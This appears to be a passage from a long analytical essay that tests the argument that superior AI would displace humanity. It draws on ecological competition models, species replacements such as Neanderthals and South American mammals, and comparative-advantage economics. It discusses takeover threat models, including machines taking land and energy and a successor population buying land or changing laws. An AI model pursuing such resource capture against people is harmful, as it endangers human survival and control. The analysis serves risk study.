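Whether competitors can coexist depends on both how much their needs overlap and how unequal they are. The ecologist Peter Chesson separated these two factors in what is now known as modern coexistence theory. Two species have a niche difference if members of each species hinder one another more than they hinder members of the other. This protects a species that becomes rare, because its few remaining members face little competition from their own kind. A fitness difference is one species' average advantage in competing for what both need (a narrower meaning of "fitness" than the expected rate of reproduction). According to *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences*, Chesson found that species can coexist stably only when the niche difference is greater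 than the fitness difference.

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the overlap between humans and machines is √(ab), which is 0 if neither affects the other. The machines' competitive advantage is (K₂ ÷ K₁) × √(a ÷ b). Humans survive if this advantage is less than 1 divided by the overlap. In the example, the advantage is 5 and the overlap is 0.1, so the limit is 10 and humans survive. If a and b both rise to 0.2, the advantage is still 5 but the limit falls to 5, and humans die out.

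Whether humans survive would depend on both how much better the machines are and how much the two sides' needs overlap. If their needs overlap completely, the slightest advantage is enough to eliminate the other side, but with an overlap of 0.001, humans could survive a competitor with a 500-fold advantage.

Ecologists sort the causes of coexistence in the same way. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* distinguishes equalizing mechanisms, which shrink the fitness difference between competitors, from stabilizing mechanisms, which reduce their niche overlap. Handicapping machines or enhancing humans would be an equalizing mechanism, and keeping machines off farmland would be a stabilizing one.

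A niche difference can be large enough for two species to coexist in one setting but too small in another. In one experiment, two aquatic species used different parts of the light spectrum and were about equally good at competing for phosphorus. When phosphorus was scarce, the difference in light use probably helped them coexist. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* explains that the same difference could not save the weaker species when nitrogen was scarce, because the other species was much better at competing for it. The successor argument assumes a very large advantage, so a slight difference in needs would not be enough to answer it.

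Exclusion is less common in nature than Gause's work might suggest. In *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961), the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many species of phytoplankton, tiny drifting organisms that get their energy from light, share the same water. They all need light and much the same few nutrients, and the water is well mixed, so a few species should have eliminated the rest. Hutchinson suggested that conditions change too quickly for this to happen, with the seasons giving another species the advantage before the leading one can eliminate its competitors.

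Later ecologists have added other explanations, including predators that hold back the most common species and the storage effect, in which species respond differently to changes in the environment. All of them weaken the idea that when species share a resource, one must die out. But Hutchinson's explanation only works if changes in the environment sometimes favor the losing species, and they would never favor humans if machines were better competitors in all conditions.

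### What would humans and machines compete for?

Gause began his chapter on *Paramecium* with an idea from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who thought living things compete for usable energy from the sun rather than for raw materials, which are plentiful in air, water and soil. Solar-powered machines would use the same energy supply.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2025) puts the world's total energy supply in 2024 at 592 exajoules. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts data centres' electricity use that year at about 415 terawatt-hours. The table converts both into average power and compares them with food and sunlight. The food figure assumes 8.2 billion people eating 2,400 kilocalories a day. The sunlight figure multiplies the Earth's cross-sectional area by the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square metre.

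| Energy flow | Average power in terawatts |
|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 | 0.05 |
| Food eaten by all humans | 1 |
| World energy supply, 2024 | 19 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 |

People eat the equivalent of about one part in 180,000 of the energy in the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the world economy uses the equivalent of about one part in 9,000. That leaves plenty for everyone today, but growth would use up the surplus sooner than its size suggests. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 310 years. If a machine economy started at today's world total and doubled its energy use every year, it would reach that level in about 13 years.

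Land would run short long before that. Crops store around 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, often less, so feeding people takes little energy but a great deal of ground. Farms and pasture already cover more than a third of the world's land. A solar panel turns roughly a fifth of the light into electricity, so a field can supply far more energy to a machine than to a person. (What that would do to the price of the field belongs to "Could people who earn nothing from work survive?")

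In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues deny that AI competes with humans for resources at all. The four are AI researchers, one at Google and the others at universities in Montreal. Like Butler, they argue that machines depend on humans. Humans provide AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and the systems could not maintain themselves without them. The researchers compare this to people's dependence on plants for oxygen, and think mutual benefit is far more likely than competition.

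They make an exception for a world where machines run the entire supply chain without people, from mining and shipping to power plants and chip factories. They do not expect this in the foreseeable future, and they think each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. Their argument is therefore a good one for the present, when data centres use about 0.25% of the world's energy. The successor argument concerns the exception, because it assumes that machines can do all productive work.

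Even before then, dependence is weaker protection than Richards and his co-authors suggest. Cattle depend on farmers for almost everything, yet forest animals lose their habitat when farmers clear land for cattle. Similarly, AI systems that depended on a few thousand technicians and owners could still take up land and power that everyone else was using.

A population can also harm another without competing for its food. Before working with *Paramecium*, Gause grew brewer's yeast together with a slower-growing species, *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*, in a liquid with plenty of sugar. Alcohol, a waste product of both, stopped their growth before the sugar ran out. Each unit of the slower species held back brewer's yeast about three times as much as a unit of brewer's yeast did, largely because it made more than twice as much alcohol. When Gause let in more air, this ratio fell to 1.25.

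In the equations, a stands for any harm that one population does to another's growth, and consuming shared resources is only one source of it. Richards and colleagues accept this in principle. They list changes to the climate or to a species' niche among the ways one species can cause another's extinction, citing early land plants, which may have helped to kill off three-quarters of all species by altering the atmosphere. They reply that humans control AI's effect on the climate, which is true as long as people decide how much AI infrastructure gets built.

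Heat could become the machines' most important waste product, because almost all the energy they use ends up as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square metre, or some 2,000 terawatts over the whole planet. Machines running on nuclear power would release that much heat if they used about a hundred times today's world energy supply. People would then have to farm in a much hotter climate, even if the machines never touched their farms.

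Machines can also operate where people can't live, which is the best reason to expect the overlap to be small. Deserts, the deep sea and space are poor places to grow food, but a vacuum doesn't damage chips. Gause found that species with different strengths push each other into the zones where each does best. But a machine economy would stay off fertile land only if the land were worth less to it than the effort of taking it, or if somebody kept it out.

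### What the equations leave out

In the equations, each population grows whenever there is room, so the number of machines is whatever the environment will support. *Paramecium* cannot agree to stop sooner, but machines have owners, at least at first, and owners or governments can choose a lower number. Suppose a is 0.2, which is enough to eliminate humans in the earlier example, but a law caps the machines at 2,500 instead of 5,000. They then take up 500 human places, and 500 people survive. This lasts only as long as someone enforces the cap, and a country that raised its own cap might gain an advantage over the others.

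Humans don't always multiply when there is room, as low birth rates in rich countries show. Carrying capacity is therefore a poor guide to the future human population, with or without machines.

The equations don't include trade, but a negative *a* can represent some of its effects, because each machine then makes room for more humans. If *a* were −0.1 in the worked example and *b* stayed at 0.1, the human population would settle at about 1,485. Gause saw a similar benefit in his tubes, where *P. caudatum* at first grew better alongside *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the two together kept the bacteria closer to the density that suited *P. caudatum*. As the food ran short, the benefit disappeared and *P. aurelia* drove *P. caudatum* out. If people prosper alongside AI while land and energy are plentiful, they can't infer that they will still prosper when both are scarce.

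Law can let people keep resources that a competitor would use better. A retired farmer who owns a field keeps it even if a neighbour would get twice as much out of it, whereas *P. caudatum* had no claim to bacteria it had not yet eaten. People can also plan, for example by reserving farmland decades before anyone wants to build on it. A successor population could plan too, probably better than people can. If it wanted the land, it might buy it early or try to change the law, and the equations would then understate the danger.

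## What happened when species met, and did intelligence decide it?

Moravec's claim that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors" can be tested against past encounters. Many did end in extinction, but usually because the newcomers ate the residents, infected them or ruined their habitat. The more intelligent species had no consistent advantage.

### South American mammals

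Moravec's example was the meeting of North and South American mammals, which biologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. The isthmus of Panama joined the continents about 3 million years ago, although *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* cites evidence that some animals crossed earlier. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) report in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* that 45 per cent of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of those in North America, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones.

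Moravec described South America as populated by marsupials, but they shared it with many placental mammals, including sloths, armadillos, monkeys and several kinds of now-extinct hoofed animals. More than a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in the Americas, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

His story fits the sparassodonts best. These close relatives of the marsupials were South America's main mammalian predators, and some had sabre teeth. Placental carnivores (cats, dogs, bears, weasels and their relatives) later took over their role. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, tested whether the carnivores had displaced the sparassodonts. If they had, the two groups should have lived at the same time and contained animals of similar size and diet. The palaeontologists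 counted the species of each group in each period, estimated body mass from teeth or published figures, and inferred diet from how much of a tooth was suited to grinding.

About 91 per cent of sparassodonts lived mostly on meat, whereas the first placental carnivores, which arrived about 7 million years ago, were small omnivores related to raccoons. The last small meat-eating sparassodont disappears from the fossil record about 0.8 million years before its first placental counterpart, a relative of the weasel, appears. Among large predators, the gap between the sabre-toothed sparassodont *Thylacosmilus* and the sabre-toothed cat *Smilodon* is 1.2 to 2 million years. Competition with these later counterparts therefore can't have caused the sparassodonts' extinction.

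Missing fossils could create such gaps, and Prevosti and his co-authors found more species in periods with more fossil sites. They still think the gap between the large predators is real, because collectors have searched the rocks from the sparassodonts' last period for more than a century without finding a cat fossil.

The sparassodonts were also declining long before any placental carnivore arrived. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, estimated how fast species appeared and died out, allowing for gaps in the fossil record. From about 17 million years ago, sparassodont species died out faster than new ones appeared. These rates showed no significant correlation with the diversity of other predators. They did correlate with prey diversity, atmospheric carbon dioxide and the rise of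 the Andes, although some of these correlations differed between the two main datasets.

In *No evidence for niche competition*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024) compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two species of *Smilodon* lived, and concluded that the sabre-tooths probably never met. The study adds only a little evidence, because its main comparison rests on 28 fossils.

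For the other mammals, Carrillo and colleagues used 19,878 fossil records to investigate why northern immigrants became much more diverse. Northern mammals did not cross more readily than southern ones, and those that crossed did not produce new genera significantly faster. The difference came from extinction among southern natives. Between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in South America and by 25 per cent in North America. The table gives the estimated extinction rates for native mammals, in extinctions per genus per million years.

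| Period | South America | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene (11.6 to 5.3 million years ago) | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million years ago) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Early and middle Pleistocene (2.6 to 0.126 million years ago) | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The exchange peaked in the Pleistocene, when natives were dying out at nearly the same rate on both continents. If northern mammals were outcompeting southern ones, the southern extinction rate should have been highest during that peak. Many southern genera had already died out by then. Carrillo and colleagues point to a wave of extinctions in the Argentine Pampas about 3.3 million years ago that eliminated 37 per cent of the region's genera. It came just after a meteorite impact and during a period of cooling. However, they can't date the Pliocene extinctions precisely enough to tie them to that event, and most of their southern fossils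 come from outside the tropics.

The immigrants may still have done harm as predators. In *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals*, Faurby and Svenning (2016) reasoned that South American mammals had evolved without effective mammalian predators, so those able to colonise the north should have been the ones that were hard to catch. When Faurby and Svenning included species that have since died out, they found that large animals and tree-dwellers had indeed done better there. They concluded that the pattern fits predation but not competition.

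Placental carnivores may have hunted more efficiently because their larger brains made them more intelligent. More specialised teeth would explain it equally well, and nobody has separated the two effects. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the old account of South American mammals as less competitive was "oversimplified". That account is too simple to support a general rule about superior competitors.

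### Introduced species

People have repeated the South American experiment thousands of times by carrying species to new places, and those species have contributed to many extinctions. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* cites a 2019 count by Tim Blackburn, Céline Bellard and Anthony Ricciardi of the recorded causes of extinctions worldwide. Introduced species were among the causes for 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 extinct plants, more often than hunting, harvesting or farming. Many extinctions have several causes, so introduced species did not necessarily cause all of these by themselves.

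Invading species have contributed to bird extinctions mainly by preying on birds, and rarely by competing with them. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) lists 279 species and subspecies that have died out since 1500, or very probably have. Invaders contributed to 152 of these losses. They preyed on 117 of the birds, degraded the habitat of 31, brought disease to 29 and competed with six, or about 4 per cent of the 152. Some birds were harmed in more than one way.

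Competition is also a rare cause of extinction in the wider record. In *Biotic Globalization* (2003), the ecologist Mark Davis argued that introduced competitors had caused few known extinctions, and that predators and diseases were the greater danger. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines later examined all documented vertebrate extinctions linked to invaders. According to The New York Times (2008), they attributed four-fifths to introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats.

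Plants can't eat one another, so they provide a cleaner test of competition. About 2,000 introduced plant species now grow wild in New Zealand, roughly as many as the native ones, yet Sax and Gaines counted only three native plant extinctions there. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* reports no conclusive case anywhere of introduced plants alone causing a native plant's extinction.

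Sax explained to the newspaper, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." But a competitor usually has the advantage only in some places, so the weaker species can survive in the others. This is the kind of niche difference that allows coexistence in the competition equations.

These counts probably understate competition, because it works slowly. A tree can live for centuries after its seedlings have stopped surviving, and most introductions are recent. Competition is also hard to separate from other causes. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales, partly by taking their food and partly by spreading a virus that kills reds and rarely harms greys. Red squirrels survive in Scotland, on islands and in a few other refuges.

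Refuges matter a great deal. Nearly 79 per cent of the extinct bird species in Szabo and colleagues' list lived on oceanic islands, where many had never encountered rats or cats and had nowhere else to go. Humans live on every continent, which protected them against every earlier rival. Against a successor that could also live anywhere, humans would be in something like the position of island birds, with no experience of a more capable species and no other planet to retreat to.

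None of this depended much on intelligence. Brown tree snakes wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds, and in Hawaii, introduced mosquitoes spread a malaria parasite that has no brain. Parrots are among the most intelligent birds, yet Szabo and colleagues found that they are one of the families that have lost disproportionately many species.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the closest precedent for the successor argument. They were human, made tools, used fire, and hunted much the same animals as the people who replaced them. They lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years. Tom Higham and colleagues (2014), in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*, dated remains from 40 European sites. They concluded that Neanderthals disappeared between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans (*Homo sapiens*)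 for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), William Banks and colleagues proposed that Neanderthals died out because modern humans outcompeted them. They combined the locations of archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate to work out where each population could live, and found that the two used similar environments. During a mild phase after a severe cold spell, Neanderthals in south-western Europe retreated southwards even though the climate would have let them stay. Modern humans were spreading at the time, so Banks and colleagues attributed the retreat to competition.

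This argument depends heavily on dates. In *Radiocarbon dating casts doubt on the late chronology of the Middle to Upper Palaeolithic transition in southern Iberia* (2013), Rachel Wood and colleagues re-examined supposedly late Neanderthal sites. They used better methods of removing contamination and got much older ages, which makes it doubtful that Neanderthals survived in the south as long as Banks and colleagues assumed. The finding that the two populations used similar environments depends less on the dates, and it suggests that their needs overlapped a lot.

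With so much overlap, a small advantage is enough for one population to displace the other. Suppose that a region could support 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,000 modern humans, and that each individual hinders the other population's growth 90 per cent as much as that of its own. Under the Lotka–Volterra equations, both populations persist. If better clothing or nets let the region support 1,120 modern humans, a full population of them hinders the Neanderthals as much as 1,008 extra Neanderthals would. That is more than the region can support, so the Neanderthals die out. The 12 per cent improvement could have come from an invention that any Neanderthal was able to copy.

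William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki modelled the effect of a difference in culture between the two species in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016). In their model, a larger population sustains a higher level of culture, which in turn lets the same land support more people. A small group of modern humans that arrives with a higher level of culture can therefore keep growing and learning until it displaces a larger Neanderthal population. This is more likely if populations grow faster than cultures change, because the Neanderthals then have too little time to catch up.

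Gilpin and his co-authors also tried a version of their model in which modern humans learn better, but they did not need that assumption, because one population can exclude another of equal intelligence. If that is what happened, the Neanderthals lost because modern humans had accumulated more knowledge, and newcomers with the same brains but a poorer toolkit would have failed.

Oren Kolodny and Feldman went further and assumed that neither population was better at anything. In their model, *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift* (2017), small bands die out at random and offshoots of other bands replace them. Modern humans keep arriving from Africa, but Neanderthals do not migrate the other way.

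A simple version shows why this is enough. Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands, 99 of them Neanderthal and one modern. All bands are equally likely to die out or spread, so each band's descendants have a 1 per cent chance of eventually filling the continent. The modern band will probably disappear. But if another arrives each time one disappears, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 per cent after 69 arrivals and 90 per cent after 230. Once modern bands fill the continent, Neanderthals cannot return because none are left.

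Kolodny and Feldman offered this as a null hypothesis, meaning the explanation to rule out before claiming that modern humans were superior, and found that they could not reject it on the evidence for a wide range of assumptions. The hypothesis doesn't explain why so many people came out of Africa and none went in. Africa may have had a larger population, but that may itself reflect some advantage. Still, if people sometimes gave up a place to machines and never got one back, machines could likewise end up with every place without being better at anything.

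Krist Vaesen and colleagues also left modern humans out of their simulations in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), which followed Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone was likely to eliminate only the smallest populations. When they added Allee effects (difficulties that come with low numbers, such as finding a mate), populations of up to 1,000 could die out if no more than a quarter of women gave birth in a given year. With inbreeding, Allee effects and random variation in births and deaths together, populations of every size they tried could disappear.

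Genetic evidence supports the premise that Neanderthals were few and scattered. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues (2024), in *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction*, studied a late Neanderthal, found in a French cave, whose lineage had gone about 50,000 years without mixing with other Neanderthals, including some who lived nearby. But small numbers don't explain why Neanderthals survived several ice ages and then disappeared across a whole continent within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Newcomers could have driven an already sparse population to extinction merely by occupying the valleys between Neanderthal groups, which would have made it harder for them to find partners.

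In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), Axel Timmermann, a climate scientist at Pusan National University, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across a map of changing climate and vegetation, interbreeding and competing for food. Abrupt climate changes made little difference, and neither they nor interbreeding produced a realistic extinction. The extinction was realistic only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting food. Timmermann suggested that this advantage might have come from hunting techniques, resistance to disease or higher fertility.

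The simulation is good evidence against climate as the main cause, since Neanderthals had lived through similar swings before. It is weaker evidence for superior ability, because Timmermann had to choose the size of the advantage and chose it to match the known dates. Other sizes might have matched them too. Kolodny and Feldman reproduced the replacement with no advantage, and we can't tell from a single extinction which model is right when both predict it.

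Modern humans probably caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. The main evidence is that so many Neanderthal populations vanished so soon after modern humans arrived. It is far less clear how much of this was due to intelligence. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. In *Neandertal Demise* (2014), Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the usual claims of modern human superiority, including better weapons, a broader diet and more complex language, and found that the archaeological record did not support them.

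One proposed biological difference between modern humans and Neanderthals is in a gene called TKTL1. Anneline Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, found that the modern version led to more of the cells that produce neurons than the Neanderthal version did. They worked with animal embryos and laboratory-grown brain tissue, so their results are far from showing that modern humans were more intelligent. Other researchers soon replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version.

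Modern humans were not certain to survive, even if intelligence gave them an advantage. Arev Sümer and colleagues sequenced DNA from people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic (*Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, 2024). These people belonged to a small population that has no descendants alive today.

### Replaced or absorbed?

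Neanderthals left descendants, since most people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from them. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes. They dated most of the interbreeding to between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, based on the length of the Neanderthal DNA segments, which get shorter with each generation. Sümer and colleagues dated the interbreeding that all non-Africans share to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago.

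Different people carry different pieces of the Neanderthal genome. Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey (2014), in *Resurrecting Surviving Neandertal Lineages from Modern Human Genomes*, recovered about a fifth of it from 665 living people. With billions of carriers, far more copies of many Neanderthal genes exist now than when Neanderthals were alive. Some Neanderthal lineages have therefore been very successful if we count genes, though there are no people left who live as Neanderthals did and have mostly Neanderthal ancestors.

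Some researchers think absorption was the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution by recurrent small-scale immigrations of modern humans* (2025), Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini calculated what happens if small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal populations and having children there. In their model, modern human genes replace almost all the Neanderthal ones over 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither group has an advantage.

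That is several times longer than the overlap Higham and colleagues found in Europe, although the two populations had met earlier in western Asia. The Neanderthals' own genomes are a bigger problem for the idea that modern humans gradually diluted them. If that had happened, the last Neanderthals should have had many recent modern human ancestors. Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues sequenced five Neanderthals who lived between about 39,000 and 47,000 years ago and found no sign of recent mixing with modern humans (*Reconstructing the genetic history of late Neanderthals*, 2018). Five is a small sample for a continent, but dilution should have been easiest to see in Neanderthals who lived this late.

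We can't infer from the 2 per cent how many Neanderthals joined modern groups either. If 5,000 Neanderthals had merged with 50,000 modern humans, the combined population would have started with about 9 per cent Neanderthal ancestry. Natural selection could then have reduced that share, because Neanderthals lived in small populations, where harmful mutations build up. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen estimated in *The Genetic Cost of Neanderthal Introgression* (2016) that such mutations made Neanderthals at least 40 per cent less fit than modern humans. Iasi and colleagues found that selection removed many Neanderthal segments soon after the mixing.

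Modern humans probably replaced Neanderthals as a population and absorbed a minority of them. The absorption happened through children who grew up in modern human groups, since the mixing shows in those groups' descendants. Unenhanced humans could be absorbed in a similar way if their successors were enhanced humans who could have children with them. AI systems can't interbreed with anyone, so they could take over only knowledge and habits from humanity, and the people who had passed these on could still disappear.

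### Great apes

The other great apes, humans' closest living relatives, are the example behind Russell's gorilla problem. All of them survive under the dominance of a more intelligent species, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes every one as endangered or critically endangered. The Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra has fewer than 800 individuals left.

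Samantha Strindberg and colleagues named the causes in the title of their 2018 paper, *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees in Western Equatorial Africa*. Using surveys from 2003 to 2013, they estimated that about 360,000 western lowland gorillas remained and that the number was falling by 2.7 per cent a year, a rate that would halve the population in about 25 years. Around 80 per cent of the region's gorillas and chimpanzees lived outside protected areas.

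Hunters kill gorillas and chimpanzees for meat, and logging roads give them access to the forest. Disease can be just as destructive. *Ebola outbreak killed 5000 gorillas* (Bermejo et al., 2006) described the deaths in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. People also infect apes directly. *Pandemic human viruses cause decline of endangered great apes* (Köndgen et al., 2008) showed that common human respiratory viruses had killed chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, at a site where researchers and tourists came to see them.

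Forest clearance comes closest to the process in the successor argument. People clear forest for palm oil or timber, not to harm orangutans. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* that Borneo lost about 148,500 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the forest, but most of the losses occurred in forest that was still standing. The most likely explanation for those losses is that people killed the animals for meat or for raiding crops.

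A few ape populations are doing well because people have worked hard to protect them. In the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 in 2015–16. Including a second population in and around Bwindi in Uganda, there are now more than 1,000.

In *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas* (2011), Martha Robbins and colleagues compared two levels of protection. All the gorillas lived in national parks with patrols against poachers. Some groups were also used to people, and guards stayed with them all day and vets removed snares and treated infections. Between 1967 and 2008, these groups grew by 4.1 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years. The groups protected only by patrols shrank by 0.7 per cent a year.

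A dominant species can therefore reverse the decline of a weaker one, at least where the weaker one needs little land and someone will pay. Setting aside a park was not enough for the gorillas, which also needed constant personal attention. They had no part in the decision to protect them, and much of the money comes from tourists who each pay well over a thousand dollars for an hour with them. Bornean orangutans are clearly intelligent too, but they live on land suited to growing oil palms.

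### Intelligence as a cause

The history of humans and large animals offers better evidence that intelligence matters. After modern humans spread around the world, most of the largest land animals outside Africa died out, including mammoths and giant sloths. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of the evidence, reports that most researchers now accept that people at least contributed, although climate change remains a credible rival explanation. The extinctions were overwhelmingly of large animals, which fits hunting because large animals breed slowly and can't make up for even modest losses.

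The damage may have begun with much earlier human relatives. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) used fossils from the past four million years to show that large carnivores died out faster as hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, evolved bigger brains. The hominins may have stolen the carnivores' kills, which would be competition in the strict sense. But hominin brains grew over much of the period, so anything else that changed steadily would also correlate with the extinctions, as Faurby and colleagues found that changes in vegetation did.

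Larger brains seem to have helped the threatened animals too. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out during the same wave of extinctions. After allowing for body mass and how closely the species were related, they found that mammals with larger brains were more likely to survive. They had expected this because larger brains may make behaviour more flexible. A species that can change its habits has some defence against a more intelligent one, and humans change their habits more readily than any other animal.

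The record also shows that intelligence achieves little by itself. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all that time gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans lived alongside people without collapsing. Their worst losses came in the last century or so. Human brains had not improved, but there were billions more people, with guns, chainsaws and a world market for palm oil. Individual intelligence made this possible, but the damage came from population growth and accumulated knowledge. An AI system might not need 300,000 years to reach that stage, because it can start with what humans have written down and multiply as fast as its owners can build chips.

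None of the losing species built the one it met, so these precedents are all imperfect guides to AI. People can influence how many AI systems exist and what they are for, at least at first, whereas Neanderthals had no say in how many modern humans came from Africa, where they settled or what they wanted. But what people want from AI also brings it closer to them than any natural rival has been. Companies build it to do human work, train it on human knowledge and install it wherever people already live, while apes could live apart from people in forests that nobody wanted until recently.

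## If machines did every job better, would human work still earn a living?

Step 2 of the successor argument is that machines do all productive work better than people, and step 3 is that people can then no longer earn or hold resources. David Ricardo gave economists a reply to the part about earning in 1817, when he showed that a country can gain from trade even if its trading partner makes everything more efficiently. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether people could live on what they earned.

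### Reports and chairs

Suppose that in an hour a person can write one report or make two chairs, and a machine can write 100 reports or make 50 chairs. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to make a chair, it could have written two reports, while the person could have written only half of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in chairs, which means that she gives up fewer reports for each chair she makes, even though she makes chairs more slowly.

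With a fixed number of machines, both sides gain if the person makes chairs and trades them for reports. She won't accept less than half a report for a chair, because she could write that much herself in the same time. The machine's owner won't give more than two reports, because the machine could make a chair in the time it takes to write two. Her two chairs an hour therefore bring her between one and four reports. If they trade one report for each chair, she gets two reports an hour instead of one, and the owner gives up one report for each chair instead of two.

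Now suppose that anyone can copy the machine and rent a copy for $1 an hour. Fifty chairs then cost $1 to make, so a chair can't sell for more than 2 cents, and the person earns at most 4 cents an hour. If she wrote reports, she would earn 1 cent an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in chairs and still gains from trade. Her 4 cents buy four reports, the most she could have earned in an hour when machines were scarce.

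Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which workers can live and raise the next generation. Whether someone can live on 4 cents an hour depends on the price of food and shelter. If machine labour were the only cost of growing food, a day's meals might cost a cent. But if the meals also took $2 worth of land, water and fuel, a person earning that wage would have to work about 50 hours to eat for a day.

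Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that in Ricardo's model of trade, a large enough partner makes both goods itself and sets their relative price, which the small partner has to accept. Machines that anyone can copy would be the large partner, so Ricardo's model does not imply, as people sometimes think, that machines would specialise and leave the other jobs to humans.

### How scarce would machines be?

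The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case for human jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. He thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, and his main candidate is computing power.

In his example, an hour-long medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI system provides it and $200 if a human doctor does. The same computing power could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor keeps her patients.

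Smith adds that this argument holds however cheap computing becomes, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, and diverting AI from them would cost more and more. That may happen, but it is a prediction about demand and doesn't follow from Ricardo's reasoning. People put machines to their most valuable uses first. As machines multiply, unless new uses appear just as fast, the added machines do less valuable work and the rent for all of them falls to the value of the least valuable job they still do. In the chair example, a person makes two chairs while a machine makes 50, so she can earn at most one twenty-fifth of the machine's rent. For her to earn $20 an hour, machines would have to rent for at least $500 an hour.

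Restrepo's figures suggest that computing power would be very scarce at first. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and he puts the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If a machine needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's work, the world's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Replacing 8 billion people would take another 16 to 23 doublings of capacity, or about two decades at one doubling a year.

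Machines might need much less computing than that. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.)

Computing power might also grow more slowly. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published reply to Restrepo, reports that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013. The chips that run most AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. The reply also cites an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people will remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

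Smith claimed only that well-paid human work was possible. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that its argument depends on some limit on data centres, and said the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need. He recommended laws to prevent this. His argument is sound if physical bottlenecks or governments hold machines back, but Moravec predicted extinction in a completely free market.

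### Rising wages, then falling wages

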